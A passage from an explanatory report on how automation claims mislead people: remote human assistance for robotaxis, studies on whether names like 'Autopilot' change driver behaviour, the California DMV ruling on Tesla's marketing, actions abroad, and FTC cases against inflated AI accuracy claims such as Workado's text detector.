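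Bad advice is a more serious concern. The companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe suggestions, yet the Waymo car in Austin acted on a wrong answer about a school bus. The assistant who gave the answer was in Michigan, so distance probably did not cause the error. A car can use its own sensors to reject a suggested path with a cyclist in it, but rejecting a wrong answer is much harder when the car requested help because its software was uncertain.

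In March, Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance and said he was preparing a bill with reporting requirements (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### What would make the human share checkable

Markey's letter asked for the most important figures: the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and the share in which a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. The same idea works for software that takes orders or makes purchases. For each version of a product and each place where it operates, a vendor would need to publish:

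- the number of miles driven or tasks attempted;
- the number of times a person helped, whoever employs that person, with separate counts for remote driving, advice, completing a task and checking a result before delivery;
- how often the help changed the outcome, and how many hours of work it took;
- what the system does when nobody is available to help;
- any mapping, labelling or rehearsal that staff did for that particular place or demonstration.

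Presto could not have reported 95% under these rules, because the off-site workers would have counted. Amazon would have to separate labelling from receipt checks. Tesla could still stage an event on a rehearsed route, but viewers would know about the rehearsal.

Companies have reasons not to disclose these figures. May Mobility told Markey that they would mislead because each company counts differently, which is a good argument for a shared definition. Waymo called its request rate a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. That may well be true, but prosecutors say Saniger also called Nate's automation data a trade secret, and an outsider can't tell a legitimate refusal from a dishonest one. An independent auditor could check the figures without publishing all the details. Waymo has paid the testing company TÜV SÜD for one audit of its remote assistance. The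 audit examined training and whether staff were only advising the cars, but Waymo's summary doesn't include the request rate.

Publishing these counts could also encourage companies to make their cars request help less often, even when they need it. Waymo's cars sometimes request help when they could safely proceed, but the car in Austin was right to request help with the school bus. Regulators would therefore need to consider the number of requests alongside crashes and traffic violations, so that a car doesn't look more autonomous merely because it proceeds without help it needs.

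## Do product names and claims change how people use the system?

A robotaxi can signal a trained employee for help when its software is uncertain what to do, but a car with driver assistance depends on its driver to notice the system's mistakes. Critics of names like "Autopilot" fear that such names lead drivers to overestimate the system and therefore stop watching the road and crash.

A system's name changes what people think it can do, and the way a company presents it can change how people behave at the wheel. The evidence that names cause crashes is much weaker. The car's design also affects how closely drivers watch the road, probably more than the name does.

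### What drivers think cars can do

In a survey by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety centre, 52% of 2,000 UK drivers and 72% of 2,000 US drivers thought they could already buy a fully self-driving car, according to What Car?'s *More than half of drivers think they can buy a self-driving car*. Understanding has improved recently. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that 58% of 2,898 US vehicle owners correctly identified full automation in April 2026, up from 43% in 2024.

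Owning an advanced car doesn't seem to help people understand automated driving much. Streetsblog USA (2021) reported that in a 2021 J.D. Power survey, 37% of drivers understood what an automated car can and can't do, compared with 32% of Tesla owners. People who said they knew "a great deal" about such cars were less likely to answer correctly.

A 2016 AAA survey of 1,000 US drivers is harder to interpret because two accounts of it differ. The Truth About Cars' *Automatic Emergency Braking Won't Always Stop a Crash* (2016) reports that 71% of those familiar with automatic emergency braking believed, wrongly, that it would prevent all crashes. But Fortune (2016) says the same group believed the brakes are designed to avoid crashes without the driver's help. That is roughly true of some systems, since AAA's tests that year included some cars designed to prevent crashes and others designed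 only to make them less severe. The 71% may therefore include many people who were only slightly mistaken.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people a year. From 2019 to 2025, more drivers came to trust Level 2 systems to reduce crashes, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. The growing trust in Level 2 may be justified, because the systems have improved. In 2025, 44% of drivers were still very or extremely concerned about relying too much on Level 2 systems. The respondents had just watched a video explaining the levels, however, so they were probably better informed than most drivers.

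### What people infer from a name

None of these surveys can separate the effect of a name from everything else people have heard about a system. AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018) reports that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves, but AAA did not include a neutral name for comparison.

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed 2,005 US drivers by telephone. Interviewers gave each driver only the names of two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five, and asked which activities would be safe while using them. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3%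 for the other names.

About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is far too large to be chance. The gap may partly reflect Autopilot's reputation, because some people would have recognised the name and remembered news stories about Tesla.

A name can also make people expect too little. InsideEVs reported that only 27% of respondents thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Cadillac's Super Cruise, although it was the only one of the five systems that didn't require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

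Defenders of "Autopilot" point out that the word comes from aviation, where pilots remain responsible for a plane while its autopilot is on. In that sense, the name suits a Level 2 system well. But few drivers are pilots, and Teoh's results show that many drivers understand the word differently. Pilots also have professional training and, at cruising altitude, usually have more time to take over than drivers do.

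### The same car under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) tested whether the way a company presents a system also changes how people drive. Ninety people who had never used a Level 2 system drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its logos covered, on about 31 miles of highway. Before driving, half learned about the system under the name "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The others learned about it under the name "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed what it could do. Both versions included the same safety information, and neither included anything false.

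| Result | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to cars at its sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it doesn't respond to cars behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

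Before the drive, 88 of the 90 people correctly answered that they would have to pay attention the whole time. Yet the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the road. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system. A word like "Supervised" in a product's name reminds drivers of a duty that nearly everyone in this experiment already understood, but it doesn't identify the hazards the car will miss.

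Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so the extra hands-off time is a sign of confidence, not misuse. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the name, because the researchers changed much more than the name. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator of its video read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. The results are better evidence about the effect of a whole style of marketing than about the effect of a name alone.

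A live demonstration had an even larger effect on one measure. People who watched a researcher use the system on the road kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for those who watched a video. A salesperson's test drive may therefore influence a buyer more than the system's name does.

These results may not carry over to AI agents. A driver has to watch continuously and react within seconds, while an office worker can often check an agent's output before using it. Confident marketing could still persuade people to skip that check, but an experiment with cars can't measure this.

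### What owners believe and do

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 people who regularly used Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Autopilot. Like Teoh, they asked about taking both hands off the wheel, but they asked about doing so for only a few seconds.

| System | Thought it safe, knowing only the name (2018) | Thought it safe, regular users (2021) |
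|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 47% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 26% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 74% |

Super Cruise users had evidently learned that their system allows hands-free driving. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel, but Autopilot users were about as likely to think hands-free driving was safe as people who had only heard the name "Autopilot".

The survey found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road. Most of them meant in free-flowing highway traffic. Many also admitted to being more distracted with the system on. Among Autopilot users, 44% said they texted at least sometimes while using it, compared with 18% when driving without it. For Super Cruise users, the figures were 49% and 14%.

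The survey answers aren't entirely reliable, since 6% of Autopilot users said they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system off. But Super Cruise users were the most willing to stop watching the road. If names were the main influence, Autopilot users should have been. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that design and marketing both contributed. Super Cruise commercials, for example, showed drivers clapping along to a song. The groups also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't show how much each factor mattered.

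Other research is more reassuring. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, an online survey, drivers reported monitoring their car's performance most of the time. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, an on-road study, found that drivers were no less alert with the system on and were more cautious about using it in difficult conditions. Survey respondents may exaggerate how careful they are, but these results are a reason not to assume that most users behave like the least careful ones.

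### Do drivers learn the limits?

If owners quickly discover what a system can't do, a misleading name should matter only for the first few drives. Singer and Jenness describe an earlier experiment by Beggiato and Krems that supports this. Its 51 participants read accurate or misleading descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and then used it on three simulated trips. Their beliefs about the system became more accurate as they used it. People who had read an overstated description ended up trusting the system least, so exaggeration can also hurt the vendor.

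Drivers learn the limits less well on real roads, because they may never encounter them. In a later study of 15 people on real roads, drivers tended to forget the limitations they hadn't experienced. The Cadillac drivers became more confident after their trip. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly believed the car would slow for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. Some differences between the two groups shrank because people given the cautious material became overconfident too.

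A system that often makes mistakes may keep its users more alert. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study, Tesla drivers described becoming complacent with Autopilot but not with the test version of FSD, despite its bolder name. This is probably because they had to correct FSD often. The effect weakens as the software improves. Several of the 17 FSD users in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used it for at least 90% of their driving. If a dangerous mistake happens once every 50,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will see one about every four years.

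Attention seems to fall with experience. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten people driving a Volvo with a Level 2 system were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month. In a larger study of 29 Volvo drivers, two groups became more distracted during the month, but a third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

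Drivers also learn to satisfy the car's attention checks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. By the fourth week, first reminders to pay attention per 1,000 miles had risen by 26%, but warnings that escalated had fallen by 64%. The drivers responded faster, often by nudging the wheel, but they looked away more often around the alerts.

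Changing a system's design may do more to keep drivers engaged than changing its name. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who watched videos of worrying traffic situations. Owners whose cars let them steer slightly without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Most of the other owners wrongly believed that their systems worked the same way, so the difference probably didn't depend on what owners believed.

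### From a name to a crash

An experiment by Körber and colleagues comes closest to linking a company's claims to crashes. In a German driving simulator, people read introductory material that either encouraged or discouraged trust in a Level 3 system. Those encouraged to trust it spent more time looking away from the road, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. However, the researchers didn't vary the system's name, and a Level 3 system is meant to let drivers look away.

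First impressions of a system can also keep affecting people's behaviour after their stated trust in it has changed. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, primed 42 people to trust a system too much or too little and then showed them videos of it at work. The participants' stated trust soon matched how well the system performed, but their behaviour still depended on the priming.

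The Cadillac experiment found only weak evidence of danger on a real road. When the system unexpectedly handed back control, 23% of the AutonoDrive group (roughly eight drivers) took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group (roughly two). The difference was not statistically significant at the four-second cutoff the researchers had chosen for their test.

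The link from inattention to crashes is much better established. IIHS researcher Ian Reagan said in 2020 that, as far as IIHS knew, investigators had found driver disengagement to be a major factor in every fatal crash involving partial automation that they had examined. NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot also found many inattentive drivers. But a crash report seldom shows why a driver stopped paying attention. In the Florida case, lawyers blamed Tesla's descriptions for the driver's trust in Autopilot, but he had also dropped his phone.

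An ordinary experiment is far too small to measure the effect of a name on crashes. The 90 Cadillac drivers together covered about 2,800 miles, while Tesla reports one major collision per 5 million miles with FSD. Tesla's switch to the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, which Lambert reported, could provide a better test. Crashes there are still too rare to compare, but Tesla could compare new European customers from before and after the change by how often their cars reminded them to watch the road. This would work only if Tesla didn't alter the software or the reminders at the same time.

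## When is the marketing of driver assistance unlawful?

In California, marketing driver assistance is unlawful if the marketing would mislead buyers. Regulators don't have to show that a product's name causes crashes. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, decided that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) was misleading. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing, but it kept its licences and owed no refunds. It has sued to overturn the decision.

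Buyers and investors seeking money from Tesla over similar claims have found it harder to win. Germany and China have dealt with product names through negotiation and official instructions. Britain has passed a law that makes some of this marketing a crime.

### What the DMV objected to

The DMV opened its investigation in May 2021. In July 2022 it filed two complaints, one against Tesla's licence to make cars and one against its licence to sell them. In the complaint about sales, the California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), the department listed four statements from Tesla's marketing, mainly on its website:

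- the name "Autopilot";
- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability";
- the sentence about a system "designed to be able to" make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat;
- a passage about a car that works out the route, drives through city streets and freeways, drops its owner at the entrance and parks itself.

The DMV argued that buyers would take the two names to mean that the car could operate as an autonomous vehicle, and that no Tesla on sale could do so.

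The California DMV relied on three rules in its case against Tesla. The state's Vehicle Code bans untrue or misleading statements in car advertisements, a state regulation bans advertising statements that are not based on facts, and a consumer-protection law bans sellers from claiming that a product has characteristics it lacks. Under the Vehicle Code, the DMV didn't have to prove that Tesla meant to deceive anyone, only that Tesla should have known, with reasonable care, that a statement was misleading.

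While the case was pending, California passed a more specific law against marketing that would lead a reasonable person to believe a car drives itself. Legislators drafted it partly because of Tesla's product names, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla’s Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*. The DMV also used this law against Tesla.

Sources disagree about when the case began. The DMV's announcements date the accusations to November 2023, but its original complaint is stamped July 2022. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) explains that the department researched the case for about a year after its first filing, then set out its claims in a motion on 20 November 2023. The original complaint doesn't cite the newer law, so the DMV must have added that argument later, perhaps in the same motion.

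### Tesla's defence

Tesla's first argument was that the DMV had waited too long. The company had used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and said it had relied on the department's "implicit approval". Tesla said that the DMV had investigated the name "Autopilot" in 2014 without taking action, and had left a ban on the term "self-driving" out of its draft regulations (Stumpf, 2023, *Tesla Claims DMV Implied Approval of Autopilot and FSD Branding*).

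This argument is about fairness to Tesla. A company that has spent years building a brand has some reason to complain when a regulator objects late. But buyers don't know that the regulator once chose not to act, so that decision can't make the product's name any clearer to them.

Tesla also invoked the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and said that its advertising was truthful. US courts don't protect misleading advertising under that amendment, so this defence depended on whether Tesla's advertising misled people. Tesla said it had "clearly and consistently" explained that its cars need supervision.

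In June 2024 an administrative judge refused to dismiss the California DMV's false advertising case against Tesla, without deciding whether the DMV was right, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Judge Juliet Cox of the state's Office of Administrative Hearings heard the case in Oakland from 21 to 25 July 2025. Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California’s Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025) reported that the DMV wanted to suspend or revoke Tesla's licence to sell cars in California. That week Tesla was also on trial in Florida, where a jury later found it partly to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash.

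### How the judge read the two names

Cox considered Tesla's marketing and surveys of how people understood it, and reached different conclusions about the two names. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the main passages.

A vendor can break the law with a name that is true on one fair reading if another reasonable reading is false. "Autopilot" was not "unambiguously false", and Tesla had long defended the word by analogy with aircraft, but Judge Cox found that a reasonable person could also believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention. She placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of sellers who use ambiguity to mislead while keeping some deniability.

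Cox called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla, which had charged between $8,000 and $15,000 for the product, had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally.

Tesla also defended the "designed to be able to" sentence as a statement about its future intentions. Cox rejected this defense because the sentence was in the present tense. Tesla had also suggested elsewhere that a person was in the driver's seat only for "legal reasons," which implied that the technology was ready. A car buyer will probably read "designed to" as a description of the car, even if an engineer might read it as a goal.

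Openly labelled forecasts are harder to challenge. The Los Angeles Times observed that Elon Musk had made wilder claims than those on the website, but had usually hedged them with words like "expect" and "hope". The DMV left those forecasts out of its list of statements.

### A suspension that never took effect

Cox proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days, which Tesla called "draconian". Tesla's Fremont factory builds around half a million cars a year, so a 30-day stop would have affected roughly 40,000 cars. The judge replied that without such a penalty there was no reason to believe Tesla would stop misleading the public, and that changing the wording again would not be much of a burden.

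The DMV had also asked for restitution, meaning payments to people who had lost money. Cox refused because the case had not established any measurable financial loss and calculating one would be impractical.

Mui and Nieves (2025) reported in *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales* that Judge Cox finished the proposed decision on 20 November 2025, but that it did not become public until 16 December. On that day the DMV adopted Cox's findings and softened the penalty. It permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days, until 14 February 2026, to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. The 90 days mentioned in news reports is how long the DMV had delayed the sales suspension.

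According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could comply by confirming either that it had stopped using "Autopilot" for driver assistance or that its cars could operate without a human actively monitoring them. The DMV was therefore willing to accept the name if the cars could operate without that monitoring.

The threatened suspension depended entirely on "Autopilot", the name the judge had criticised less severely. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, said this was because Tesla had changed its marketing of FSD during the proceedings. By then the company had replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

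In January 2026 Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada, which went further than one state's regulator could have required. It also replaced the $8,000 one-time purchase of FSD with a $99 monthly subscription. On 17 February the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had done enough to keep its licences.

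Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* points out that these changes also suited Tesla, because they steered owners towards a paid subscription. But a subscription is a fairer way to sell software that may never become autonomous, because subscribers pay for what the car does now and can cancel. Someone who paid $8,000 in advance may have been paying mostly for the promise of future autonomy.

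### Does anyone have to prove that buyers were confused?

Tesla said the DMV's decision came from a case in which "not one single customer" had reported a problem. A spokesperson declined to explain how the company knew this. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla asked the Superior Court of California to reverse the decision and said the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser.

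Tesla mainly argues that the DMV never proved that any real consumers were confused. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla also says that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that they need supervision.

The lack of customer complaints is weak evidence, because a buyer who wrongly trusts a system may never discover the mistake. Surveys are a better test, and one that Tesla commissioned from its own expert showed that the names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about the systems' abilities, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. "At least partly confused" is vague, and most buyers evidently were not confused. But a third is a large share of customers for a safety-critical product, and a reading can be reasonable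 even if most buyers don't share it.

Experiments give Tesla some support, since nearly everyone in the Cadillac study of names and marketing knew they would have to keep watching the road.

Tesla's point about warnings would be stronger if the warnings had only qualified claims that were otherwise true, for example by saying that a system works only on highways. But the warning that "Full Self-Driving" does not make the car autonomous contradicts the claim, and the buyer has to guess which statement to believe. The DMV had made this argument in its original complaint.

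Adding "(Supervised)" to the product's name is a better remedy than a disclaimer further down the page, because everyone who sees the name also sees the qualification. The DMV accepted this change, but Germany's transport ministry later did not.

Tesla has already complied with the decision but still has a practical reason to keep fighting it. Owners and crash victims can cite an official finding of misleading advertising in their own lawsuits, though other courts won't necessarily have to follow it.

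### Why buyers and investors have had less success

Four sets of US proceedings over Tesla's claims have turned on different questions.

| Who brought the case | What they had to establish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | The advertising would mislead reasonable buyers | DMV ruled against Tesla, which has sued |
| Car buyers in California | Enough of them had seen the same false statement to sue as a group | Appeals court ruled for Tesla |
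| Investors | Tesla and Musk had misled shareholders | Appeals court ruled for Tesla |
| Crash victims in Florida | Tesla was partly to blame for the crash | Jury ruled against Tesla, which has appealed |

In August 2025 a federal trial judge allowed some Tesla buyers to sue as a group over a statement on the company's website about its cars' hardware. The legal blog post *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) quotes the judge's reasoning. Because Tesla sells directly to the public through its website, the judge thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the software had first read Tesla's description. The judge also reasoned that any news articles and videos the buyers had seen would have reinforced that description.

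On 16 October 2026 the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order that let buyers of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement, Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported. The ruling was about whether the buyers could sue together and did not establish that the statement was true.

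The trial judge's inference seems plausible for most buyers, but some will have ordered a car after a test drive or on a friend's advice without reading about the hardware. The DMV was not seeking damages for each person who had read the website, so it only had to show that Tesla had published misleading statements to the public.

Buyers can still sue individually, but a claim worth a few thousand dollars may cost more than that to pursue. Stumpf mentions a British owner who obtained about $10,000 after taking Tesla to court over software that did not work as promised. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the California drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and to clarify when people can bring deceptive-advertising claims as a group.

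The investors lost their appeal on 2 December 2025, two weeks before the DMV announced its decision. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit pointed to Tesla's statements that its technology needed a "fully attentive driver". The judges wrote that Musk's claim, read fairly, was that a driver with the technology is safer than one without it, not that the technology drives more safely than people do.

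Tesla's warnings helped it against the investors, but it lost the DMV case despite them. This may be partly because courts expect investors to read a company's statements together, while a car buyer may see little more than the product's name. The two cases also involved different statements and different laws, which may also have affected the results.

Tesla's executives have also encouraged a broader reading of Musk's statements than the appeals court adopted, by saying that FSD is ten times safer than a human driver.

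### Nobody in Washington has ruled on Tesla's safety figures

The California case covered names and descriptions. It did not cover Tesla's claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human drivers.

NHTSA or the FTC might be expected to deal with those figures. NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the FTC regulates advertising, including safety statistics, and expects companies to have evidence for a claim before they make it. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims in May 2026, the agency referred the questions to the FTC, which declined to comment. Consumer groups and US senators had urged the FTC to investigate how Tesla marketed Autopilot and FSD, but it had brought no enforcement action against the company by then.

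The FTC may be investigating the figures privately or may have other priorities, so its inaction doesn't mean that it has approved them. But the division of labour between regulators has left a gap. NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot led to a software recall to address driver inattention, without a ruling on the name. A state department made the official ruling on the names, and its power over Tesla comes from its right to license car dealers.

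### Germany asked for a different name

Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving when it brought the system to Europe. Germany's federal transport ministry still called the name misleading on 6 October 2026, because a person has to supervise the car.

The ministry got the name changed through talks, without a five-day hearing. Lambert reports that Tesla offered to call the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" during talks in September with the transport minister, Steffen Bilger. The two sides also agreed that in Germany the system may exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%. The version that Dutch regulators approved can reportedly exceed it by up to 50%. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the German version could therefore drive at up to 55 km/h and the Dutch version at up to 75 km/h.

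In return, Germany is supporting Tesla's application for approval across the EU. This gave the company a strong commercial reason to give up the name. Tesla still uses it in the United States, where it needs no such approval to sell the product. Negotiation worked much faster than California's case, which took more than four years from investigation to decision. But a minister can't always offer something as valuable in return for a concession, and such an agreement doesn't create a legal rule for other carmakers.

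Tesla changed little else on its German website. The site still told buyers that the car would drive them "almost anywhere" with minimal intervention, under their active supervision, and that the system was "7x safer" than human drivers. The new name describes a Level 2 system much better than the old one, but the safety figure has the same faults as before.

### South Korea and the right to use what you bought

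Tesla's problem in South Korea is mainly whether its cars can use FSD, not how well FSD drives. *Tesla Misled South Korean Customers About Automated-Driving Tech, Consumer Group Alleges* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that only about 20% of the Teslas registered in the country can use the software. These cars came from the US, and South Korea accepts American safety standards for them under a trade agreement. Most Teslas there come from Shanghai and don't qualify. In 2025, 99% of the new Teslas sold in South Korea could not legally use FSD.

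Tesla nevertheless offered the software to their buyers for more than three years, often for a single payment of about 9 million won ($6,700). In early November 2026, the advocacy group Citizens United for Consumer Sovereignty prepared a complaint to the Korea Fair Trade Commission. In it, the group accused Tesla of advertising FSD as "coming soon" and posting a demonstration filmed in South Korea, without making clear how few of the cars on sale could use the software.

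These are allegations, and Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Nobody outside the company knows how many people bought the software for cars that can't use it. But Tesla's own testimony supports part of the complaint. The head of its Korean business told a parliamentary hearing on 8 October that the company had not formally asked the transport ministry to test FSD. Tesla applied for certification two weeks later.

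"Coming soon" is a forecast, which is usually hard to prove false when someone makes it. But buyers will reasonably assume that the company has at least asked for permission to sell the product. If the complaint is right, Tesla misled buyers about what it was doing at the time, so a regulator need not wait to see when the software arrives.

The group asked for administrative fines, a referral to state investigators and a temporary ban on marketing FSD for ineligible cars. The commission had begun an inquiry into Tesla's FSD advertising earlier in the year. As in California, owners have had less success getting refunds. In late October, a South Korean court rejected a lawsuit seeking refunds for FSD.

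### Rules made in advance in China and Britain

California's DMV had to show that particular statements were misleading, and Tesla had already used them for years. A government can also restrict in advance which terms carmakers use. In April 2025, weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems can do and to avoid terms like "autonomous driving" in advertisements for them. Tesla had removed "FSD" from the product's Chinese name the month before. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* quotes Gordon, who in December asked the company to brand its cars properly "as they've done in other markets", evidently referring in part to the Chinese name change.

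A list of banned words is easy to enforce because nobody has to survey buyers or argue over what a reasonable person would think. But a carmaker can still imply that a car drives itself by using words that aren't on the list, or by showing a video of a driver with her hands behind her head.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. It also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse users about whether it can drive itself safely and legally on the road. Prosecutors would need to show that confusion was likely, not that a particular buyer was confused or lost money, so Tesla's "not one single customer" defence would not help much. In 2025 the British government said it planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. Until the new offences apply, Britain's general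 rules on unfair advertising cover misleading names for driver-assistance systems.

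## What have regulators done about false performance claims for AI products?

Britain's reserved terms and California's law on car marketing cover only vehicles. For most other AI products, US regulators rely on decades-old general bans on deceptive selling. The FTC has used its ban against the makers of an AI-text detector, a weapons scanner, a "robot lawyer" and an automated sales agent. All four companies settled. Two agreed to pay a total of $243,000, and the others paid nothing.

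These cases set a clear standard for anyone who advertises an accuracy figure, but regulators have enforced it mostly against small firms, years after their products first went on sale. No US regulator appears to have brought such a case against a leading AI developer over the reliability of its agents.

### What makes a claim deceptive

The FTC (1983) told Congress in a letter that a deceptive claim must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers and must be material, meaning that it probably affects which products they buy or how they use them. The FTC doesn't have to find a customer whom the claim actually misled.

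A company is liable for any false meaning that reasonable people could take from its claim, as with "Autopilot" in California. It isn't liable for every misunderstanding. It can sell "Danish pastry" made in America, because hardly anyone will think it came from Denmark. The FTC also considers the audience, and judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. An AI vendor could therefore mislead restaurant owners with a benchmark score that it could fairly quote to engineers.

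Obvious exaggeration, or puffery, is usually legal, but the exemption is narrow. The FTC once rejected a television antenna seller's defence that "electronic miracle" was harmless puffery, because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerations more believable. A precise figure such as "98.3% accurate" is not puffery. Materiality is seldom in doubt either, since the FTC presumes that explicit claims and information about a product's safety or effectiveness are material.

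### Evidence before the claim

A company also needs substantiation, meaning evidence it holds before making a claim. Under the FTC's (1984) policy, a company that makes an objective claim without a "reasonable basis" breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true. In practice, the FTC often won't sue if later evidence has proved the claim, but it won't wait for a company to run the missing tests.

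An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have those tests. If an ad doesn't say what evidence supports a claim, the amount required depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A weapons scanner therefore needs stronger evidence than a program that suggests headlines. Software vendors will rarely be able to use cost as an excuse for not testing, because running a program on a few thousand documents is cheap.

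The policy doesn't set a minimum number of tests. The FTC's later order against the text-detector company requires evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". For an accuracy figure, that should mean a recent test of the product on sale, on the kind of material customers will give it, using the same measure as the advertisement. The test also has to be large enough, because a detector that gets 98 of 100 documents right might have a true accuracy anywhere from about 93% to nearly 100%. Safety figures need far more data because the failures that matter are rare.

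### An accuracy figure for the wrong kind of text

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. From November 2022 it advertised an accuracy of 98%, later 98.3%, for text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It sold the tool mainly to marketers and other writers, for up to $49 a month.

The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* traces the tool to a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' test on academic text, and Workado had run no tests of its own. The students had also published results for other kinds of text, where accuracy was at best 74.5%. The model recognised only 53.2% of non-academic AI-written text.

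The FTC wrote that the tool would do "barely better than a coin toss" for a marketer checking AI-written copy. The comparison is fair for AI-written text, but a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writing. If the two published results came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts.

Even so, a teacher would be unwise to rely on the tool. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, at those rates the tool would catch 53 of them and wrongly flag about 38 of the other 900. Around two in five of the students it flagged would be innocent.

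The order became final in August 2025 and lists no payment. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its AI detectors work. It must also email customers about the settlement and, within a day of making a claim, describe the evidence for it on its website. The last requirement is unusually useful to buyers, because such a description in 2022 would have let anyone see that the test covered only academic writing.

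### Weapons scanners in schools

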